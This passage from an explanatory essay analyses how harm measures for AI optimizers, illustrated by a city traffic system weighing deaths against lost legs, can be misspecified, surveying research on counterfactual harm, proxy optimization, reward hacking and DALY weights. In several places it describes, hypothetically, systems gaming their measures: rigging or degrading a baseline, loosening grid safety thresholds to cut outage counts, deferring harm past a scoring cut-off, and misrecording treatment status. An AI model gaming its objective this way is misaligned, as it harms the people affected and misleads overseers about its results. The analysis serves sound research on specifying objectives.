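Richens and colleagues find this last figure unreasonable, since the gentle drug leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would. Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. The same problem affects any test that compares a medical AI with doing nothing. The objection is only partly fair, because the rule of Richens and colleagues also gives credit for benefit. If the risky drug were the only one available, their rule would recommend it over no treatment as long as λ was below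 3. But they used values of 10 and 100 for aripiprazole and described relatively large values as appropriate in medicine. Following the rule at either value would mean withholding the risky drug, and 50 patients in every 100 would die instead of 20.

Beckers and colleagues prove that computing harm under their definition is intractable in general, though they expect most real cases to involve few enough variables for a computer to check every possibility.

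### From one person to a whole population

A measure for a city has to combine the harms of many people. The obvious method is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) start with this method in *Quantifying Harm* but doubt that a plain sum is enough. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, but one policy's victims all belong to a single poor minority and the other's are a random selection. Many people would consider the first policy worse, although the sums are equal. The sum also cannot distinguish a policy that is certain to harm one particular person from one that spreads the same total risk over everybody. Whether many small harms can ever outweigh a death is a separate dispute.

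The proposed remedy for unfairness is to list, in advance, the groups that a policy must not single out. If the average harm to any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount, the policy gets a fixed penalty. This would catch some forms of displacement, but it would also create an incentive for an optimizer to keep each group just below the threshold or to move harm onto an unlisted group.

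Another proposal is to adjust probabilities to match how people treat risk. In the example given, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves the chance of a fatal accident, from one in a million trips to one in two million. Most people still prefer to drive at the limit, and a measure can reproduce that preference by treating such small probabilities as zero. This would be a dangerous rule for a city, even though it describes how drivers behave. Over 100 million trips, an extra risk of one in two million means about 50 more deaths, and a traffic system using this rule would count none of them. Almost any number of deaths could go uncounted if the risk on each trip were small enough.

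Whether an act counts as harm can depend on the choice of default. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. They argue that if everyone's default is to continue in their current state of health, taking the organs harms the visitor and leaving him alone harms nobody. But if the patients' default were survival, the hospital's refusal would harm all five under the same definition.

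### Should a new injury count for more?

Giving harm more weight than benefit can favor the option that kills more people. Gelman and Mikhaeil's *Russian roulette* (2024) compares a gun with six chambers to one with seven, each holding a single bullet. Of every 42 players, the six-chamber gun would kill seven and the seven-chamber gun six. If the two spins are independent, switching to the seven-chamber gun saves six players but kills five others who would have survived with the six-chamber gun. Anyone who counts those five deaths double gets a harm of ten against a benefit of six, and so chooses the six-chamber gun.

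The same thing could happen in traffic. Suppose a new plan cuts deaths from 20 to 15 and leaves the number of lost legs at 100. A small change in signal timing alters who meets whom at every junction, so the two plans might hurt almost entirely different people. The new plan would then save 20 people from death and 100 from losing a leg, but 15 others would die and another 100 would lose a leg. If harms count twice as much as benefits, the city will reject the new plan even though it leads to five fewer deaths and no more lost legs.

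Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating the spin of the cylinder as pure chance and judging each gun by the odds it gives a player. By that measure, the seven-chamber gun is better for everyone. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the extra weight on harm can be reasonable. They apply the same numbers to a judge who must release people before trial or impose cash bail. Out of 42 people, bail prevents six from being arrested again and causes five new arrests. A judge might well reject bail because harm done by the state is worse than harm it fails to prevent.

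Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that the preferences cover everything that would have happened under each option, not only what did happen. They show that, under mild conditions, Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy removes the extra weight on harm. The proof answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that a city should adopt the extra weight, since someone who prefers the six-chamber gun can be consistent and is still more likely to die.

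For traffic, comparing the risks to recognisable groups is probably better than guessing what would happen to each individual. If Plan B makes drivers safer and cyclists more likely to lose a leg, the city can measure that change without knowing which cyclists would have been unhurt under Plan A.

Sawant and Stensrud describe a further problem that arises with more than two options. They imagine three ways to handle latent tuberculosis, with six possible outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

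| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | Rank 1 for one sixth of patients, rank 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | Rank 2 for half, rank 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | Rank 3 for five sixths, rank 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that always switched to whichever option helped more people than it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment.

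The problem comes from counting how many people are worse off, regardless of how much, and from changing the baseline with each comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains AI systems using a harm rate of this kind, the share of people who do worse under one action than under another. A system that compared several actions in pairs by such a rate could produce the same circular ranking. Scoring every option against one fixed default avoids this because each option has a single score, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the default.

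### Rigging the baseline

A poor enough baseline can make almost any plan look harmless. Suppose the city compares its plans with switching off all the traffic signals, which it predicts would lead to 60 deaths and 500 lost legs. Plan B might harm nobody by that measure, even though at least 190 people are worse off under it than under Plan A.

An optimizer could also make the baseline worse on purpose. If the traffic system maintains the backup signal timings that serve as its default, it could let them go out of date, which would make every plan it proposed seem to prevent harm. If it only predicts what would happen under the default, it could predict too many deaths. Both possibilities follow from the definitions, but there seems to be no documented case of an AI system doing either.

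Leaving out an option can have the same effect. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead, eight seconds away. Its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the software can only do nothing or steer into the safety fence. It steers into the fence and injures the driver, Bob, but less badly than if it had done nothing, the only alternative the manufacturer gave it. Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had warned him. If a warning belongs on the list of options and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him.

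A city can make this kind of rigging harder by fixing the default before the system starts work and keeping it out of the system's control. Someone other than the system should estimate what the default would lead to. The city should also compare each plan with the other plans available, and let outsiders propose ones the system left out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an AI's behaviour limits what it can believe about the harm its decisions do relative to a baseline. Comparing those limits with independent estimates could help an auditor detect a system that believes its default is far worse than it is.

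## What is proved about missing categories and wrong weights

A city's harm measure can be wrong because it omits lost legs or gives them the wrong weight. Researchers have proved theorems about both mistakes, using simplified models in which an optimizer picks the highest-scoring outcome from a set of possible ones. Nobody seems to dispute the mathematics, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the models' assumptions fit a case like the city's.

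### Leaving a category out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of numbers, one for each thing people care about, where higher is always better. Harms fit this scheme if they are counted as negative numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | How many attributes people care about | 2 (deaths and lost legs) |
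| *s* | The state of the world, a list of *L* numbers | (−20, −100) for Plan A |
| *bᵢ* | The lowest possible value of attribute *i* | Minus the number of residents |
| *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 | The condition that makes a state feasible | The limits set by roads, money and physics |
| *U*(*s*) | True utility, or how good the state is | Minus the correctly weighted harm |
| *J* | How many attributes the proxy includes, always fewer than *L* | 1 (deaths) |
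| *Ũ* | Proxy utility, which the optimizer maximizes | Minus the number of deaths |

All three functions are continuous. *U* rises with every attribute, and *Ũ* rises with every attribute it includes. *C* also rises with every attribute, so improving any of them uses part of a limited budget. The optimizer starts from some initial state and moves through feasible states until *Ũ* is as high as possible.

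Their Theorem 1 is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If some missing attribute *k* were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would reduce *C* without changing the proxy score. That would leave room under the limit on *C* to raise an attribute that the proxy does include. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the original state could not have been final.

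Applied literally to a city that counts only deaths, the theorem implies that the system will prevent deaths by causing more people to lose a leg, until every resident has lost one. This assumes that maiming more people always makes it possible to save another life. On real roads, deaths and injuries often rise and fall together. A lower speed limit reduces both, and past some point injuring more people would save nobody. The model also sets no upper limit on any attribute, but the number of lives saved has a limit because deaths cannot fall below zero.

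A longer list of plans shows what happens with such a ceiling. Suppose there are 26 plans, one for each number of deaths from 25 down to 0, and a plan with *d* deaths leaves 75 + (25 − *d*)² people without a leg. Plans A and B are two of these, with 100 and 300 lost legs as before. Starting from 25 deaths, preventing the first death adds one lost leg, preventing the next adds three, and so on up to 49 for the last. A deaths-only system continues until it reaches no deaths and 700 lost legs, and then stops. But if a wasteful plan also led to no deaths and left 100,000 people without a leg, the system would have no reason to avoid it.

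Driving the missing attributes to their minimum is not necessarily bad overall, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Their Theorem 2 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for it to be bad. The condition is that for every utility level *u*, however low, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and true utility of at least *u* is compact, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leaves the set. If this holds, maximizing any proxy that omits an attribute brings true utility down to any given *u* or below, provided that the lowest possible value of a missing attribute is low enough.

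Compactness tends to hold when trading one attribute for another yields less the longer it continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the budget this uses. They prove that compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical requirements are met. Their example is a content recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each and a total of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, the total rises at first and then falls, ending at about 14.1 assuming no attribute can go below zero.

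### When a missing category does damage

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) uses the term "subset proxy" for a measure that leaves out some attributes. Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation of when subset proxies do damage.

Theorem 2 applies only if things can get bad enough. In Neth's example, value is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*, neither can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where the total was 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), where the total was 4. The damage is limited because beauty cannot go below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimizer would lower it that far just to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would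 drop to about −5.7.

The compactness condition also rules out any utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below some level *u*, then every state that satisfies *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 has a utility of at least *u*. Those states do not form a compact set, because the condition leaves out the minimums *bᵢ* and so lets attributes fall without limit. But proxies can still fail when utility has a lower bound. For example, passing *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 0 and 1 keeps all states in the same order, so the optimizer makes the same mistake even though the condition no longer holds. This objection undermines the claim that losses are unlimited more than the claim that there are losses, since no loss can be unlimited when utility has a lower bound.

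A missing category can also be harmless. If *x* + *y* cannot exceed 5 and the true value is *x* + 2*y*, then maximizing *y* alone also maximizes the true value. Similarly, if each prevented death caused five lost legs, and a death was as bad as ten lost legs, the city would choose the right plan by counting only deaths.

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- Minimal Balance holds when every truly best feasible state keeps at least one missing attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, an optimizer that maximizes the proxy drives all the missing attributes to their minimum, so it cannot end in a truly best state.
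- Actual Balance holds when some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

These conditions also require less agreement about values. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so people can accept either without agreeing on a numerical scale.

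Actual Balance is easy to accept for lost legs, because most residents have both legs today and a city where everyone had lost one would be worse even if nobody ever died on its roads. Theorem 1 is the doubtful step, because no real traffic system could save lives by maiming the whole population. Neth also stresses that the theorem is about the long run and doesn't show how quickly the damage comes.

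The damage can still be large when the theorem's assumptions fail. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the true utility of the best state minus that of the state the proxy selects, and actual proxy loss as the true utility of the starting state minus that of the selected state. Suppose one death is really as bad as 10 lost legs. The harm, in lost legs, is then 300 for Plan A, 400 for Plan B and 700 for the plan with no deaths. A deaths-only measure selects the plan with no deaths, although Plan A does the least harm, so the ideal loss is 700 − 300 = 400. If the city is running Plan B today, the actual loss is 700 − 400 = 300. The ideal loss is also the most utility it would be worth giving up to find and use the correct measure.

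Theorem 1 applies even to measures that count none of the real harm, because its proof requires only that the proxy rise with the attributes it includes, not that true utility does. For example, a city might reward its system for reducing emergency braking, because hard braking and crashes usually occur together. Crashes are then the missing attribute. If the system can reduce braking further by allowing more crashes, it will, and the correlation that justified the measure will disappear.

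### Counting a harm at the wrong rate

The range of trades in which a wrong weight does damage is easy to work out. Suppose one death is really as bad as *r* lost legs, but the measure treats it as equal to *m*. Consider a trade that prevents one death but makes *c* people lose a leg. A system that follows the measure accepts the trade whenever *c* is less than *m*, but the trade does good only when *c* is less than *r*. If *m* is greater than *r*, the system therefore accepts every trade with *c* between *r* and *m*, and each one does net damage equal to *c* − *r* lost legs.

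If the right rate is 10 legs per death and the measured rate is 25, the system accepts every trade that loses between 10 and 25 legs per death prevented, and all of these trades do net damage. The move from Plan A to Plan B, at 20 legs per death, is one of them, and its net damage equals 100 lost legs. These rates are plausible, since the FAA's rates for grade 2 and grade 3 injuries work out to 21.3 and 9.5 per death.

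The menu of 26 plans shows how such a measure leads a system to choose the wrong plan. Both totals below are in lost legs, and lower is better.

| Deaths | Lost legs | Cost in legs of the last death prevented | Measured total (25 legs per death) | True total (10 legs per death) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | – | 700 | 325 |
| 20 (Plan A) | 100 | 9 | 600 | 300 |
| 13 | 219 | 23 | 544 | 349 |
| 10 (Plan B) | 300 | 29 | 550 | 400 |
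| 0 | 700 | 49 | 700 | 700 |

A system that starts at 25 deaths and keeps improving its score stops at 13, because preventing the next death would cause 25 more leg injuries without improving the score. True harm falls from 325 to 300 on the way and then rises to 349. The trades that cause the fewest leg injuries come first and reduce true harm, so a trial might well look like a success. The score keeps improving after Plan A, so it gives no sign that the trades have become harmful.

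A rate that is too low also does damage. If a death counted as only four lost legs, the system would accept an extra death whenever this spared more than four legs, which increases the true harm if it spares fewer than ten. On this menu it would choose 23 deaths and 79 lost legs, a true total of 309.

Leaving out lost legs is like setting *m* to infinity, so the harmful interval starts at 10 and has no upper limit. But any finite rate above 49 also leads to the same plan as counting only deaths, with no deaths and 700 lost legs. A city could therefore add lost legs to its measure at such a rate and announce that it now counts every harm, without changing the result.

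### Counting everything is not enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies measures of this kind, which it calls tradeoff proxies. A tradeoff proxy depends on all the attributes people care about and goes up whenever any of them improves, just as true value does. It can be wrong only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant where both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction matter. Some measures that reward both would still lead the AI to sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many cheap meals as possible.

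How bad the result can get depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if, as an optimizer grows more powerful, expected true value ends up at or below η regardless of the starting point or optimization method. They prove (Theorem 6.1) that if the set of feasible outcomes is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has a true value of η or less.

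The optimizer must end on the frontier, because for any outcome off it, some other feasible outcome is better in at least one attribute and worse in none, and so has a higher proxy score. The optimizer can therefore end somewhere bad only if the frontier has a bad point. For the converse, Cross and colleagues take any point on the frontier and construct a continuous measure that rises with every attribute and has its unique maximum there.

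On the traffic menu, the worst point on the frontier is the plan with 700 lost legs. Some measures that count both harms lead to this plan, but none leads to the wasteful plan with 100,000. Any positive weight on lost legs stops the system from adding them without reducing the other harm, which it can still do if the measure leaves them out. This is the main practical difference between wrong weights and a missing category. For the same reason, a tradeoff proxy can rarely lead to the worst outcome of all. That outcome would have to be neither better nor worse in every respect than any other feasible one, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

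The protection depends on measuring the harms themselves. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also proves that any combined score that rises with every measure has its maximum on the Pareto frontier. But it adds that if the measures are only stand-ins for what people want, the truly best option can lie off that frontier. For example, if a city counts police reports of serious injury instead of the injuries themselves, the best plan for residents might look worse than another plan on every recorded figure.

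Cross and colleagues prove only that a bad tradeoff proxy exists, not how likely anyone is to choose it. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the measures that designers or training processes might produce. Cross and colleagues consider one that favours simple functions, but point out that the answer would then depend heavily on how simplicity is defined. The measure they construct in their proof may also be far stranger than a table of weights.

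Designers still have a reason to prefer fixed weights, because more flexible measures can be very hard to specify. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) considers judgements that can take any form as long as gaining more of an objective never makes an option worse. It proves that finding the option that best satisfies just two such judgements can require an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The paper therefore uses linear utilities, which give each objective a fixed weight.

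Testing a measure on examples does not guarantee safety either. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the setting rated 0 makes two trains collide. A measure could match the first three ratings but give the collision a score of 1. It would be right about three of the four settings, but an optimizer would choose the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people rate no outcome as perfect, a catastrophic measure is possible if the measure may disagree with people about even one outcome. In a continuous world, a catastrophic measure exists however low the limit on how often it may disagree with people, and however small a difference counts as a disagreement. They add that such measures aren't particularly natural. An error like this would stand out in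 a published table of weights, but it could easily go unnoticed in a measure a neural network learned from examples.

### Measures that nobody can game

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is safe to optimize. They call a proxy and a true goal hackable if the two rank at least one pair of policies (ways of acting) in opposite orders. Otherwise, they are unhackable, and improving the proxy score cannot make the true result worse.

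Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The values are for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, in that order.

| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

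Roughly, leaving harms out is safe here if together they matter no more than any single harm that is counted. By that standard, a city could safely count only deaths if all the lost legs at stake were together no worse than one death. If one death is as bad as 10 lost legs, that means no more than 10 legs could be at stake.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can follow any policy, including ones that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. In the traffic menu, suppose the city can pick plans by lottery and judges them by expected deaths and lost legs. It can mix the plans with 25, 20 and 15 deaths to create trades at any rate between 5 and 15 legs lost per death avoided. If the right rate is 10 and the measure uses 10.1, the system would accept a trade that loses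 10.05 legs per death avoided, which does a tiny amount of net harm. Considering only policies with nearly the best score, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, does not help.

The result is less severe when the options are limited. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, if at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true goal. Without lotteries, switching between any two of the 26 plans trades a whole number of legs per death. If the right rate is 10, any measured rate from 9 to 11 is then unhackable, because no available trade falls strictly between the measured rate and the right one. This suggests a city can tolerate a somewhat inaccurate weight if its system can choose only from a short list of plans.

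Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true goal under some reference policy, and such a proxy is hackable only if maximizing it gives a worse true result than that policy. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on the reference policy. A measure with a rate of 25 leads to a true total of 349, so adopting it would harm a city that now runs Plan A, with a total of 300, and help one that now runs Plan B, with a total of 400.

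### How much a capable system would need to know

A designer can usually fix a loophole after finding it, but a capable system may find others. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a hypothetical AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is judged partly by the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. Because a brief shutdown and a regional blackout each count as one outage, the count does not reflect this shift in harm from minor outages to severe ones.

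The paper's main theorem sets a minimum on the information, in bits, that an objective must contain about what its designers want if a highly capable system is to pursue it safely:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V*†, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2)

Here *V*† is the level of true value below which a result counts as catastrophic. *V̄* and *σ̄* are the mean and standard deviation of the true value that results from maximizing an objective unrelated to anything people want. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it is large when meaningless objectives almost never lead to acceptable results. *p* is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. A small *p* raises the minimum because any one safe outcome the designer describes may turn out to be impossible, so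 the designer must also describe alternatives.

The size of the minimum depends heavily on these inputs. If *V*† is 0.5, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. The paper gets a prohibitive figure for a coding system by supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. If an outcome takes a terabyte to specify, then on the paper's own reading of the formula, the probability that a random outcome is safe has trillions of zeros after the decimal point. Such a small probability may be reasonable if an outcome is a complete record of everything that happens and most random records are noise.

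The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Injuries don't fit this assumption well, since anyone who knows how bad 300 lost legs are also knows roughly how bad 301 are. The paper proves a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. It argues that grouping would barely lower the minimum if the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. But if true harm were a weighted sum over 50 severity categories, 50 numbers would specify it. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for a city only to the extent that such a sum can't express what its residents care about.

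The paper's finding that a poor proxy can still do good in a system of limited power has a parallel on the traffic menu. A system that started at 25 deaths and made only the five trades with the fewest legs per death avoided would end at Plan A, the best plan available, even with its measure set at 25 legs per death. But the city could not know to stop at five trades without knowing that the right rate was about 10 legs per death.

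## Disability-adjusted life years as a harm measure

Health statisticians publish figures that can be used to calculate how many lost legs are as bad as one death. They measure damage in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or ill health. The World Bank published the first estimates in 1993 to compare the burden of different diseases. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) now covers 204 countries and territories. Its latest edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the world lost 2.8 billion DALYs in 2023, about 65% of them to early death.

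### The formula and the traffic plans

The total has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

In disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a death counts as the number of years the person could still have expected to live. An injury counts as the number of years it lasts, multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (a loss equal to death). *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) gives a weight of 0.039 for the long-term loss of one leg with treatment, which presumably means an artificial leg. Every victim in the traffic example has 40 years left, so a death counts as 40 DALYs and a lost leg as 40 × 0.039 = 1.56.

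- Plan A: 20 × 40 + 100 × 1.56 = 956 DALYs
- Plan B: 10 × 40 + 300 × 1.56 = 868 DALYs

Plan B scores better at this weight, because about 26 lost legs equal one death and Plan B adds only 20 for each death it prevents. But it would score worse at any weight above 0.05, which is inside the 95% uncertainty interval of 0.023 to 0.059 that Salomon and colleagues give. They also give a much higher weight, 0.173, for losing a leg without treatment.

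| Weight of a lost leg | Lost legs per death | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan | Fewest DALYs on the menu of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.023 (low end, treated) | 43.5 | 892 | 676 | B | 3 deaths, 559 lost legs |
| 0.039 (treated) | 25.6 | 956 | 868 | B | 12 deaths, 244 lost legs |
| 0.05 (break-even) | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | tie | 15 deaths, 175 lost legs |
| 0.059 (high end, treated) | 16.9 | 1,036 | 1,108 | A | 17 deaths, 139 lost legs |
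| 0.173 (untreated) | 5.8 | 1,492 | 2,476 | A | 22 deaths, 84 lost legs |

Most of the interval lies below 0.05, so on these figures B is still more likely to be the better option. On the longer menu, moving the weight from one end of the interval to the other changes the best plan by 14 deaths and 420 lost legs. Choosing a plan when the weight is this uncertain is a matter for the rules that combine severities.

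The result also depends on how many amputees are treated with artificial legs. If more than about 8% went without treatment for life, the average disability weight would exceed 0.05 and Plan A would score better. A city could therefore make Plan B score better by recording every amputee as treated, even if it fitted no artificial legs.

### Whose years count, and in which year

The 40 years cancel out of the comparison only because every victim has the same number left. Suppose the people who die have 20 years left and those who lose a leg have 60. A death then counts as 20 DALYs and a lost leg as 2.34, and Plan A has the lower total, 634 against 902. A system told to minimise DALYs can therefore lower its total by moving fatal risks from young people to old ones. Residents may not want that, even though many people would agree that a death at 80 is a smaller loss than a death at 20.

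The timing of the count can distort the measure more. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of assigning disability to years. The incidence-based method, used above, assigns all 40 years of an amputee's disability to the year of the crash. The prevalence-based method, which the GBD adopted in its 2010 edition, counts everyone living with a condition in a given year and multiplies that number by the condition's weight. A lost leg then adds 0.039 this year and another 0.039 in each later year, while a death still adds all its lost years at once.

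If the city used the GBD's method for a one-year score, Plan A would score 804 DALYs and Plan B 412. Plan B would still have the lower score if losing a leg were counted as being as bad as dying, with 700 DALYs to Plan A's 900. The method is reasonable for tracking a country's health, and after 40 years under the same plan it would give the same yearly totals as the other method, because 40 years' worth of amputees would then be alive. As a yearly target, however, it encourages deferring harm, because 39 of the 40 years that each amputee lives with the injury fall after the cut-off date.

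Discounting is less of a problem here because it reduces the years counted for deaths and injuries in the same proportion when the victims have equal time left, so it does not change the choice between the plans. The GBD no longer discounts future years, but economic evaluations often do, commonly at 3% a year, which reduces 40 years to about 23.

### From survey answers to weights

In 1993 a panel of public health experts assigned weights to six classes of disability. For a 1996 revision, a small group of health professionals compared, for example, extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people with a disabling condition. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (2026) objects that these professionals came mostly from rich countries, so people living with the same conditions in Africa, South Asia and Latin America had no say. Since its 2010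 edition, the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study has surveyed the general public instead.

Salomon and colleagues combined answers from 60,890 people. About half came from the 2010 surveys, which included household interviews in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania, a telephone survey in the United States and an open web survey. The rest came from online panels in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. For the main question, respondents read brief, plain descriptions of two imaginary people and said which was healthier.

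No one had to put a number on anything. The researchers inferred the distances between conditions from how often people disagreed, using a method called probit regression. If *s₁* and *s₂* are the severities of two conditions, the model is in essence

share of people who call the first condition worse = Φ(*s₁* − *s₂*)

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A 50–50 split means that the conditions are equally severe. If 84% of people pick the same one, it is one unit worse. This can work even when individuals are fairly unreliable. Of 7,810 people who answered the same question twice in one sitting, 71% gave the same answer, against the 50% that random guessing would produce.

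These severities have no zero and no point that stands for death, so the researchers needed a second step to place them between 0 and 1. For this they used answers to a different question, which asked people to compare the benefits of programmes that save lives or improve health. These answers gave rough weights for some conditions, and the researchers fitted a straight line between the severities and the log-odds of those weights:

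*s* = *a* + *b* × ln(*w* / (1 − *w*))

The constant *a* sets how bad every condition is compared with death. An error in it would multiply every condition's odds, *w*/(1 − *w*), by the same factor and leave the conditions' order unchanged. A factor of 1.3 would raise the weight of a treated lost leg from 0.039 to 0.05, enough to tie the traffic plans, and the weight of blindness from 0.187 to 0.23. The comparisons of who is healthier could not reveal such an error, however many people answered them, because none of them involves death.

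This second step is the weaker one, as Salomon and colleagues acknowledge. In the four European countries, many people seemed to answer the question about programmes at random, so the researchers discarded those answers. They relied instead on a small number of replies from the 2010 web survey, whose participants had chosen to take part and were mostly (93%) people with higher education. The GBD's ranking of injuries therefore has much better support than its exchange rate between injuries and deaths, which the traffic plans depend on.

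The surveys also offer only limited support for multiplying a weight by the number of years. Some participants imagined that both conditions in a pair lasted a week, and others that both lasted for life. The two groups' answers had a correlation of 0.981, which supports using one set of weights for short and long conditions. It does not show that 40 years without a leg is 40 times as bad as one year, because the two conditions in a pair always lasted equally long. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people who become paraplegic suffer most at first and then partly adapt.

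### Several conditions in one person

Adding weights could push a very sick person's total above 1, which would make being alive count as a greater loss than death. *The burden of brain disorders in Norway* (2026), an analysis of GBD data, explains that the study avoids this by combining weights multiplicatively:

combined weight = 1 − (1 − *w₁*)(1 − *w₂*)

A person who is blind (0.187) and has lost a leg (0.039) has a combined disability weight of 1 − 0.813 × 0.961 = 0.219, a little less than the sum of 0.226. The lost leg adds only 0.032 if the person is already blind. Under this rule, a system could lower its score by shifting injuries from healthy people to those who already have a disability. The second injury probably doesn't matter less to them, since a blind person may depend more than a sighted one on being steady on their feet.

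The GBD has a separate weight for some combinations, which can reverse the incentive. Losing both legs with treatment has a weight of 0.088, but the multiplicative rule would give 0.076, and two people losing one leg each would total 0.078. The gap is wider without treatment, where one person losing both legs has a weight of 0.443 and two people losing one each total 0.346. Giving more weight to one person losing both legs seems closer to what most people would expect, since an artificial leg is more useful to someone who still has a real one.

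### States worse than death

The main alternative to the DALY is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts health gained instead of health lost. A year in perfect health is worth 1 QALY and being dead is worth 0. Researchers can value a condition by asking people how much of their life they would give up to avoid it. Someone who considers 38 healthy years as good as 40 years without a leg would give up 5% of the time, which puts the loss at 0.05, the break-even weight for the traffic plans. On the same scale, the GBD's weight for losing a leg with treatment would mean giving up about 19 months out of 40 years, and its weight for losing one without treatment would mean giving up almost seven years.

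That reading is only an aid to intuition. QALY values are meant to reflect people's preferences about their quality of life, while the GBD's weights reflect judgements about who is healthier. Some analysts convert one into the other by subtracting it from 1, but Turner and colleagues cite a Belgian study that found no straight-line relation between the two.

A QALY value can be negative, which is the important difference from DALYs for a harm measure. The EQ-5D, a common questionnaire, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. In the version used for injury research, scores run from 1 down to −0.59, with scores below 0 representing states worse than death. DALYs cannot represent such states because no disability weight exceeds 1. The highest weight in the 2013 table is 0.778, for acute schizophrenia.

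Suppose a system can keep ten people alive for 40 years in the worst state on the EQ-5D instead of letting them die. Doing so counts as a loss of 236 QALYs, but it reduces the DALY total if the state has any disability weight below 1. At a weight of 0.778, the reduction is 89 DALYs. Minimising DALYs therefore never favours letting someone die, however much they suffer. A DALY count would not have discouraged the Newark hospital that kept a transplant patient alive to protect its survival rate.

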